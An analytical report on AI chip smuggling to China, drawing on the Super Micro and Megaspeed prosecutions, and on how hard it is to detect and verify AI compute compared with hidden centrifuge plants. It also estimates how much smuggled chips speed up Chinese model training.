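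Prosecutors in New York brought the Super Micro case in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian firm called "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the average price in this case, that is about 16,000 chips.

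The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The company is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

The three people charged in March were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how many chips reached China.

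On December 8, 2026, a court unsealed a new indictment that added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, as a defendant. Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China while hiding that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Megaspeed has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

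The $300 million case came after Epoch AI published its estimate. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) reports that the defendant owns a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley and faces three counts. The table's figure of 10,000 chips assumes prices like those in the Super Micro case. The case adds little to the known total, but cases keep appearing, as one would expect if most smuggling had gone undetected.

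Other prosecutions involve less money. In another case linked to Super Micro servers, prosecutors accuse three people of seeking chips worth millions of dollars to ship to China through Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

### Do the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases overlap?

Epoch AI counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips separately. The December indictment says that defendants in the Super Micro case diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf, so Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

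The Super Micro figure, however, covers servers sold to Company-1, while the Megaspeed figure is the gap between imports and inventory. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. A chip would appear in both figures only if Super Micro sold it to Company-1 and Megaspeed later imported it. If Company-1 had sent a server straight to one of Megaspeed's customers in China, only the Super Micro figure would include it.

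Company-1 and Megaspeed appear to be different companies. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly bought its hardware from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres. The new indictment is consistent with this. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), the manufacturer placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass its checks. Company-1, however, was still receiving servers that spring.

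Prosecutors also describe an order for over 1,000 servers that Liaw wanted Sun to place through a firm in Japan, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. With eight chips each, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 chips. If all were B200s, they would equal about 20,000 H100s, or 7% of the alleged total. If the order went through, it may be missing from both figures, since neither Company-1 nor Megaspeed was the buyer on paper.

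At the other extreme, if every missing Megaspeed chip was also counted in the Super Micro figure, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. The diversion estimate would fall proportionally less, from 530,000 to perhaps 380,000, because it already assumes that many of Megaspeed's missing chips never reached China. The resale estimate does not use the Megaspeed figure, so the combined median might drop by around 100,000. Even this unlikely case would change the result much less than a different guess about the detection rate would.

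It is more doubtful whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China at all. The indictment makes this more plausible because it accuses people of diverting other servers for Megaspeed, but it does not trace the 50,000 missing chips.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US lawmakers in early December 2026 that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips. Inquisitr reports that Huang promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the scheme.

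Huang also testified that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens at the level of its "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. This fits the Super Micro case, where Nvidia's chips went to a server maker, then to a front company, and then through brokers to buyers in China. It fits Megaspeed less well because, if Epoch AI is right about the suppliers, Megaspeed bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia, which also checked Megaspeed's sites.

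The 50,000 missing chips do not contradict Huang's statement, because a gap in an inventory does not prove where the chips went. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer, so outside investigators would need to confirm its account.

### 100,000 chips as cargo

Hundreds of thousands of chips are a manageable amount of freight. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so they would weigh about 1,600 tonnes without packaging. A cargo aircraft that carries 110 tonnes could move them in about 15 flights.

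The manufacturer's prices in Epoch AI's cases work out to about $25,000 per H100 and $37,000 per B200, including a share of the server's cost, or $200,000 to $300,000 per server. At those prices, 100,000 chips are worth $2.5 to $3.7 billion. Buyers in three resale deals agreed to pay around $50,000 per chip, which would bring the total to about $5 billion.

| 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers | H100s | B200s |
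|---|---|---|
| Servers | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Manufacturer's price | $2.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 250,000 |

Legal trade in AI chips is large enough to hide the smuggling. Megaspeed, a single regional cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, so a shipment of 100,000 would not have stood out by size among its purchases. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 comes to about 58,000 servers, or 80 a day, which customs officers would have to pick out from legal shipments of identical machines.

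Smuggled AI chips, unlike specialised centrifuge parts, are identical to goods that are widely traded legally. An inspector who finds such centrifuge parts has reason to suspect them, but an AI server in Malaysia or Taiwan is usually there legally. A shipment is illegal because of its destination, which an inspector may have no way to know.

### Detection and interception

Large-scale smuggling gives investigators more chances to notice something. In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Prosecutors say Company-1 was buying far more servers than it could store or use. Epoch AI also describes a $120 million order, arranged by a broker who went by William, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. But detecting smuggling does not always stop it, and the estimate still counts that order's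 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Suppose smugglers send 100,000 chips in 100 consignments of 1,000, and inspectors have a 2% chance of finding each consignment, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. Inspectors therefore have about an 87% chance of finding at least one, but the number of chips that arrive depends on what happens after they find it.

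| What a discovery leads to | Average number of chips delivered |
|---|---|
| Inspectors seize that consignment, and the rest continue | 98,000 |
| Inspectors seize it and shut down the whole operation at once | 42,500 |
| Ten separate operations send ten consignments each, and a discovery shuts down only one | 90,000 |
| Investigators learn of the smuggling only after the last delivery | 100,000 |

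More inspections help most when a discovery quickly leads to the rest of the operation. If the chance of finding each consignment rose from 2% to 10% but inspectors only seized what they found, 90,000 chips would still get through. If the first discovery shut down the whole operation, only about 9,000 would arrive on average.

Seizures on their own would also have to be frequent to make the trade unprofitable. In two of Epoch AI's cases, the resale price was about 30% and 100% above the manufacturer's price. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler could have more than a fifth of the goods seized in the first case, and about half in the second, before losing money. The risk of prison, or of losing a supplier, is probably a stronger deterrent than seizures.

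The Super Micro case looks most like the last row of the table. The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The manufacturer audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. Prosecutors say the auditors and inspectors were shown, or were meant to be shown, non-working replicas because the real servers had already gone to China. The charges followed in March 2026, ten months after the $510 million in deliveries. In a smaller Florida case, the Department of Justice alleges conduct lasting from September 2023 to November 2025.

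*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published by EconoTimes (2026), mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, enough for almost 17,000 chips at eight per server. Checking that many servers is slow, and counting them shows little unless someone confirms that they contain working chips. Some proposals for tracking chips electronically aim to solve this problem.

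Discovering smuggling late still has some value because it can expose earlier deals and remove people who would have arranged more, as the seizure of the BBC China did for the centrifuge trade. The Super Micro investigation began with a front company and three defendants, and within nine months had reached Shao and Megaspeed. Epoch AI suggests that disrupting several large operations may have reduced smuggling.

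But chips that have arrived keep working, and with dozens of sellers in the market, others can replace the ones who are caught.

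## How visible each kind of plant is

Chips and centrifuges both need a building with power and cooling, which other people may notice. A small centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year might draw 80 kilowatts. A data centre with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 120 megawatts, about 1,500 times as much. Outsiders have little chance of finding the centrifuge plant unless someone tells them where it is. The data centre is hard to miss, but the most detailed public database has located less than half of the world's AI computing power, and satellite images can't show whether a building's chips were smuggled.

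### Power and floor space

Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, much the same as a restaurant or other food-service building. Gaseous diffusion, the method that centrifuges replaced, needs about 10,000 watts per square metre because hundreds or thousands of large compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers.

Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. A diffusion plant's heat stands out against the roughly 1,000 watts that strong midday sun delivers to each square metre of roof, but a centrifuge plant's does not. Wood and colleagues concluded in 2008 that infrared imaging cannot detect centrifuge plants. Thermal cameras have improved since then, but a sharper image helps little if it only shows a building about as warm as an ordinary one.

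Escaping gas is not much more useful for finding a centrifuge plant. Most of the plant's pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and instruments more than a few kilometres away cannot detect it. Inspectors can use these traces to check a building they already suspect, but not to search a whole country. The building can look like any other industrial site.

At 160 watts per square metre, a plant with 500 square metres of floor, slightly more than a basketball court, would draw 80 kilowatts. It might hold the 540 to 890 IR-6 centrifuges, Iran's best, needed to make one significant quantity a year from natural uranium. The same work would take 6,700 old IR-1s, which would not fit because each would have less than a tenth of a square metre. A plant for them might need ten times the space and 800 kilowatts, still under 1% of what the data centre draws.

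The figure for the data centre comes from OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists the site at 250,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a capacity of 0.3 gigawatts, including cooling and lighting. That is 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 120 megawatts for 100,000. Abilene has since grown to just over a million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's newer figures imply between 97 and 121 megawatts per 100,000, depending on how much power goes to cooling. A supply of 120 megawatts would power about 120,000 American homes, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

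Data centres also take up far more land than centrifuge plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes one under construction at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts and a footprint of 100,000 square metres. That is 1,000 watts per square metre, the ratio used in the table to estimate floor space for the two data centres.

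| Plant | Floor area | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant with several hundred advanced machines | 500 m² | 80 kW |
| Centrifuge plant with ten times the floor | 5,000 m² | 800 kW |
| Data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents | about 120,000 m² | 120 MW |
| Data centre that could do 10^27 FLOP in 90 days (325,000 H100-equivalents) | about 390,000 m² | 390 MW |

A data centre with a fixed amount of computing power is getting harder to see because it needs less electricity as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that the amount of computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, 100,000 H100-equivalents will need about 30 megawatts in three years, down from 120 now. But the largest sites are getting easier to see, because their owners add chips faster than chips become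 more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Satellites will therefore probably remain useful for monitoring frontier data centres but become less useful for finding a programme that needs only a fixed amount of computing.

### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran's enrichment programme had run in secret for more than 15 years when an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at Natanz in August 2002. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security then identified it in commercial satellite images. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants. Over the following months, visiting inspectors learned of enrichment experiments that Iran should have reported, and found traces of highly enriched uranium that seemed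 to have arrived on foreign equipment.

Fordow became public in September 2009. Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, and a few days later President Obama announced the site alongside the leaders of Britain and France. American officials said that intelligence agencies had been watching it for several years, and that Iran had declared it only after realising it had been discovered. They gave few details of how the agencies found it. Satellite images may have played a larger part than at Natanz, because Fordow is inside a mountain and tunnelling is much easier to see from above than enrichment.

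In both cases outsiders learned of the plant while Iran was still building it. Natanz did not have a complete cascade until 2006, so other governments had more than three years to respond. A state that put its centrifuges into an existing building would give other governments less to notice.

North Korea's plant remained hidden for longer. In mid-2008, Wood and colleagues wrote that investigators had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. The public learned where North Korea was enriching uranium only in 2010, when it showed the plant to American scientists.

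*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Satellites are good at confirming and measuring a site once someone has identified it. It is harder to judge how well any method finds centrifuge plants in the first place, because the public record includes only plants that someone found or that a government chose to reveal.

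### Measuring a data centre from outside

The most visible part of an AI data centre is its cooling equipment. Chips that turn a hundred megawatts into heat need rows of chillers or cooling towers, which usually stand beside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two other signs, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory.

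Even so, a tip usually comes before the satellite image, as it did at Natanz. Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then looks for the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic.

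Once they have found a site, Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the amount of heat the equipment can remove. Two short calculations then give the number of chips:

Computing power supply = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

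Number of chips = computing power supply ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 megawatts.

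In the United States, air-quality permits are a valuable check on a site's size. Backup generators burn diesel, so owners normally need a permit listing the number and power of the generators. Owners have often installed enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites, so an estimate based on generators alone can be too low.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. When it compared its cooling model with other evidence, the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. That comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. They have also made larger errors. They once mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling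 towers, and the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a building of that size. In April 2026, Epoch AI halved its estimate of how much capacity was running at Abilene, one of the most closely watched data centres in the world, after a post by Oracle implied a lower figure.

Estimates of the number of chips are less certain than estimates of power. Epoch AI usually does not know which chips a building contains, so it assumes they are the models the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. This assumption is reasonable for Google or Microsoft, but it would fail for an owner with smuggled chips, because those purchases would not appear in the records.

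Images can still expose false claims about a site. The company building the Ajman data centre announced on April 21, 2025, that its steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. Aerial photographs taken that same month showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

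### Horinger and the missing half

Epoch AI has applied the same method in China, where outsiders have fewer documents to work with. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows construction at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing land in three zones. Only two of the zones later got the kind of cooling that AI chips need.

Epoch AI judged when each building started operating by looking for moving fans, which leave coloured smears in satellite images. The first building's fans were running by June 2025. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from that building's cooling towers, but a crane still stood over a second building. By May the crane had gone, cars were parked in front of the second building and its fans were running. A third building was operating by August.

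Epoch AI estimates that these three buildings contain 81,000 H100-equivalents, and expects about 104,000 once a fourth opens in late December. The figure of 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, from Epoch AI's November 6 study, is approximate. Epoch AI's directory lists Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while its trends page listed 1.5 million in early November.

Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which need far more electricity than Nvidia's latest for the same work. The site has 170 megawatts for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene. Chinese data centres that rely on domestic chips are therefore easier to spot than American ones with equal computing power. The difference also makes it harder to estimate a site's computing power from its power supply alone. A building with Horinger's power supply and Abilene's chips would have about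 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, and might look much the same from above.

Horinger was built openly, so it tests whether outsiders can measure a site more than whether they can find one. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced that the fourth building had passed a completion check. Epoch AI's estimate also uses a published figure for how full the area's server racks are.

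Most owners of AI data centres are similarly open about having them, so Epoch AI's coverage is a useful guide to how much outsiders can count when owners make little effort to hide their facilities.

| Date | Sites covered | Share of world AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | about 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | about 96 | 46% (90% range 30–79%) |

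The range for December is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales. It does not know exactly how much it is missing.

Much of the gap exists because Epoch AI started with the largest American sites and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. A government with its own satellites and intelligence agencies could presumably find more. But the remaining computing is also harder to count, because much of it may be in smaller buildings. The 96 sites together have 15.1 gigawatts of power for their computers, an average of almost 160 megawatts each. If the other 54% of the world's AI computing used the same power per unit of computing and sat in 20-megawatt data centres, there would be nearly 900 of them.

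Researchers can also start from the number of chips that manufacturers have made. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million chips and identifies the companies that own 15.7 million of them. According to the paper, further work should account for most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unexplained. That remainder would set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a million chips could still fill several secret data centres of 100,000 each. The paper describes a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal but does not rule one out. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

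Whether a data centre is hidden may matter little for export controls. A secret enrichment plant breaks its owner's promise to declare it, so discovery alone is damaging. A Chinese company that fills a data centre with smuggled Nvidia chips has made no such promise, and selling those chips inside China is legal, so the company can build in full view. An analyst who measures the cooling equipment correctly will still not know which chips are inside or how they got there.

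The smuggled chips would not need many large sites either. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. At 1.2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 800 megawatts, enough to fill 80 data centres of 10 megawatts each, all of which could also hold other computers.

### Whether to track buildings or chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments checking an AI agreement should focus on tracking chips. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, and they cite a 2023 estimate that the world already had about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts. From outside, AI chips look much like other computing equipment. Developers can also spread training over many smaller sites, though this is less efficient, so a search confined to very large buildings could miss a very large programme.

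In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for a harder case. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the loss of efficiency will be small, and conclude that rules on AI development would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This assumption is not a finding about what developers can do now.

Scher and Thiergart also object that inspecting data centres would intrude on a great deal of unrelated activity. More than 80% of the power data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some sites run classified government networks. Inspectors would end up looking for AI chips anyway, so it might be simpler to track the chips from the start. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make them, far fewer than the number of data centres in the world.

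Tracking has to begin before the chips disappear. A government could register each new accelerator as it leaves the factory, but that would not locate the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already delivered. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their approach depends on preventing smuggling, which export controls have struggled to do. Tracking chips made in Chinese factories would also need China's cooperation, whereas Epoch AI measured Horinger without asking Huawei for access.

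Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, with more weight on chips. They think watching data centres may be enough where the parties are not very hostile, for example when a government is regulating companies at home. Their preference for chips is strongest when a state is determined to cheat. Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice with centrifuges. In Iran, inspectors could no longer monitor centrifuge production, and they could not work out how many machines were in storage by monitoring the plants alone.

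### Checks that do not depend on seeing the building

Baker and colleagues respond to these weaknesses by combining six kinds of check, which they call layers. Each layer should be able to verify an agreement on its own if states implement it fully, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The layers have to establish that owners are using declared data centres as they say they are, and that no large undeclared ones exist. The table shows how each layer would address the danger of undeclared computing.

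| Layer | How it would deal with undeclared computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Chips refuse to run work that breaks the rules | Present features are probably not secure enough |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Used with sealed servers that refuse forbidden work | Network hardware would need redesigning |
| Sensors that measure power use and other physical signs | Used with inspections that follow chips from factory to disposal | Measurements are imprecise, and many chips are already in use |
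| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a hidden site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose a hidden site | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because they think a determined government could get around them. They still see some value in these methods, even when the methods miss a hidden data centre, because a government trying to hide a large one needs extra builders, suppliers and staff, any of whom might talk.

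The technical layers are far from ready. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a capable state, and replacing the chips would be very expensive. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data-centre chips in 2023, and the same number of H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors would avoid that expense, but precise measurements might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making millions of them.

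Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work could begin much sooner. These methods rely on large AI projects involving many people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, while Meta lists 529 for Llama 3 and Google lists 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Data centres also need builders and maintenance workers. However, a government could keep a secret project's staff small and watch them closely, and fewer people may be needed as AI takes over more of the engineering.

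Baker and colleagues designed the layers for countries that have agreed to let others check on them. Without an agreement, a foreign government cannot install sensors in a Chinese data centre or interview its engineers. It could require security features in the chips its own companies export, such as a way to report their rough location, but these would not cover Chinese-made chips or older chips already in China. Whistleblowers could still come forward, though Baker and colleagues expect fewer would without regular, protected contact with inspectors. Mainly intelligence agencies and informants, the kinds of sources that exposed Iran's enrichment plants, would have to find chips that have already been smuggled.

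## What a partial supply achieves

The effect of partial leakage, where a buyer gets some controlled goods past the controls but fewer than it wants, depends on what the buyer is trying to do. A nuclear programme with half the centrifuges it wanted can still make the same weapon in about twice the time. An AI developer with half the chips it wanted can also train the same model in about twice the time, but its rivals may have released a better one by then. If the developer uses its chips to run a finished model instead, it can do about half as much work as it could with a full supply, starting on the first day.

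### Fewer centrifuges, a later weapon

Making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. At the 0.8 SWU a year that Iran got from each IR-1, this would take 6,700 machines one year, or 670 machines ten years. The enriched uranium can be stored as it accumulates, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A small plant will therefore eventually produce a significant quantity, as long as its machines keep running and nobody stops it.

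Both conditions are harder to meet over ten years than over one. The table shows how much harder if a tenth of the machines fail each year, or if outsiders have a 10% chance each year of finding the plant. Both rates are invented but plausible.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Time if all keep running | Time if a tenth fail each year, with no replacements | Chance of finishing undiscovered if all keep running |
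|---|---|---|---|
| 6,700 | 1 year | 1.1 years | 90% |
| 3,350 | 2 years | 2.2 years | 81% |
| 1,340 | 5 years | 7.1 years | 59% |
| 670 | 10 years | never | 35% |

When centrifuge failures are included, the smallest plant never finishes, because its machines wear out after doing about 95% of the work. This limit applies to a buyer who depends on deliveries, since a state that can make its own centrifuges, as Iran learned to, would replace the failed ones.

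The benefit comes in steps. A plant making 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year has 25 kg after two and a half years. That is 90% of a significant quantity, so by the IAEA's yardstick it can't yet make a weapon. It has enough less than four months later. Outsiders can't be sure exactly where the step is, since a weapon that needs only 20 kg would have been possible after two years. An unfinished batch can't destroy anything, but it shortens the time left to build a weapon and gives its owner something to bargain with.

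Each additional weapon needs another batch of enriched uranium, so a plant half the size builds an arsenal half as fast. The slower pace matters more to a state trying to match a neighbour's arsenal than to one that wants a few weapons as a deterrent.

### Chips that run models

Running a model has no comparable threshold, except at a very small scale. Each extra chip lets the owner answer more requests or keep more AI agents running.

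According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he equated to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that this allocation, mostly running DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash model, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, compared with demand of 3 to 10 trillion for DeepSeek's paid services. With half the chips, DeepSeek could process about 5.5 to 8.5 trillion, so it might have to turn some customers away but could still serve most of them.

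The small-scale exception exists because a group of closely linked chips must hold the whole model. Huawei sells systems of 384 linked chips, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider about the right size for DeepSeek's V4 models. A buyer with far fewer chips may have to run a smaller model or accept slower answers.

The value of the work probably rises a little more slowly than the number of chips, because an owner short of chips will use them for the most valuable jobs first. An intelligence agency that needs only a few hundred copies of a model gains little from another ten thousand chips, but a company selling AI agents to the public would benefit from nearly all of them.

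### How late a smaller stock makes a model

A developer with fewer chips can complete the same training run by taking longer, much as a country with fewer centrifuges can take longer to enrich uranium for a bomb. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the main training of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so they assumed the same amount as for another large Chinese model. They calculate that the same work would take about 2.4 million chip-days on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which 81,000 chips could supply in 30 days, 50,000 in 49 days, or 27,000 in 90 days.

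The difference from uranium is that a finished model loses competitive value with time. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far behind a smaller stock leaves a developer:

Lag in years = ln(1 / s) ÷ ln(g)

Here s is the developer's training compute as a share of the leader's, and g is the factor by which the leader's training compute grows each year. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, puts g at about 5 since 2020. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader was using ln(10) ÷ ln(5), or about 1.4, years ago.

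Better algorithms shorten the lag if the follower has them too. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of a each year. The leader's effective compute then grows by g × a a year, so it was at a tenth of its present level more recently:

Lag in years = ln(1 / s) ÷ ln(g × a)

One comparison gives a rough value for a. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training FLOP, 21 months after GPT-4's release. That is a reduction in training FLOP by a factor of 2.8 a year. A single pair of models is weak evidence, and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models, so the table rounds the factor to 3.

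| Share of the leader's training compute | Lag if the follower's algorithms are as old as its models | Lag if the follower has the latest algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 months | 3 months |
| A third | 8 months | 5 months |
| A tenth | 17 months | 10 months |
| A thirtieth | 25 months | 15 months |
| A hundredth | 34 months | 20 months |

The first formula gives the middle column, and the second gives the last. In both, each halving of the share adds the same number of months, whatever the starting point. Ten thousand smuggled chips therefore help a developer that already has ten thousand far more than one that already has a million.

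Both formulas assume that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's and that nothing else holds the follower back. They also assume that more training compute produces a better model, which GPT-5 showed is not always true. The estimated lag also depends on how fast the leader's compute grows. If it grew only threefold a year, the first formula would put a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute 2.1 years behind instead of 1.4, because the leader would have taken longer to build a tenfold lead.

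A follower can also train for longer. Extending a three-month run to six months doubles the total compute, which is worth three to five months according to the table. But the model comes out three months later, so the net gain is at most about two months.

### A stock that stops growing

A developer that has a tenth of the leader's compute and cannot get more will have a fiftieth as much as the leader a year later. By the first formula, its lag grows from 17 months to 29. With the latest algorithms, the lag grows from 10 months to 17. The developer's models still improve during the year, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, but the leader's improve faster. A centrifuge plant that stops growing does not fall behind in this way, because the requirement for a first weapon does not change.

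Chips can stay useful for years. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia's H800 and released the model in January 2026, more than two years after the United States stopped sales of the chip to China. Smuggled chips may not last as well in large clusters, because Nvidia does not service them. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it is an open question how easily other engineers can repair them.

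A fixed stock of chips loses its share of the world's computing much faster than the chips wear out. At the end of 2025, the median estimate of smuggled computing was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3.3% of a world total of roughly 20 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million in 2026. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the smuggled share would fall to about 1.5% by the end of 2026, even without counting other manufacturers' new chips. To keep it at 3.3%, smugglers would have to bring in about 760,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, more than in all previous years combined.

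### What the smuggled chips add to China's total

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of the AI computing power located in China. By the lag formulas, losing them would delay training by two to three months. At the bottom of the estimate's 90% range, smuggled chips are about a fifth of China's total, and the delay would be one to two months. At the top, they are more than half, and the delay would be about four to six months.

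These delays are short because the calculation treats all H100-equivalents as interchangeable, which they are not. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training work in practice as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips. At that ratio, a developer that lost 2,500 GB300s would need 20,000 to 25,000 Ascends to replace them. For a developer whose training depends on smuggled Nvidia chips, the delay could be much longer than the national average.

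xAI was competing near the frontier at the end of 2025 with slightly less computing power than the median estimate for all the smuggled chips. But it had its chips under one owner's control, and no one has shown that any buyer in China controls more than a small part of the smuggled stock.

### Scattered chips

Splitting a stock of chips among many owners barely reduces its usefulness for running models, since each owner can serve its own users, but it limits the size of training runs. The next table shows the largest run each owner could complete in 90 days if 660,000 H100-equivalents were divided equally and ran at 40% of peak speed, the utilisation assumed earlier.

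| Number of owners | H100-equivalents each | Largest 90-day run | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660,000 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | Twice the guess for Claude Mythos |
| 10 | 66,000 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Three times GPT-5 |
| 100 | 6,600 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, or a little less than Kimi K3 |
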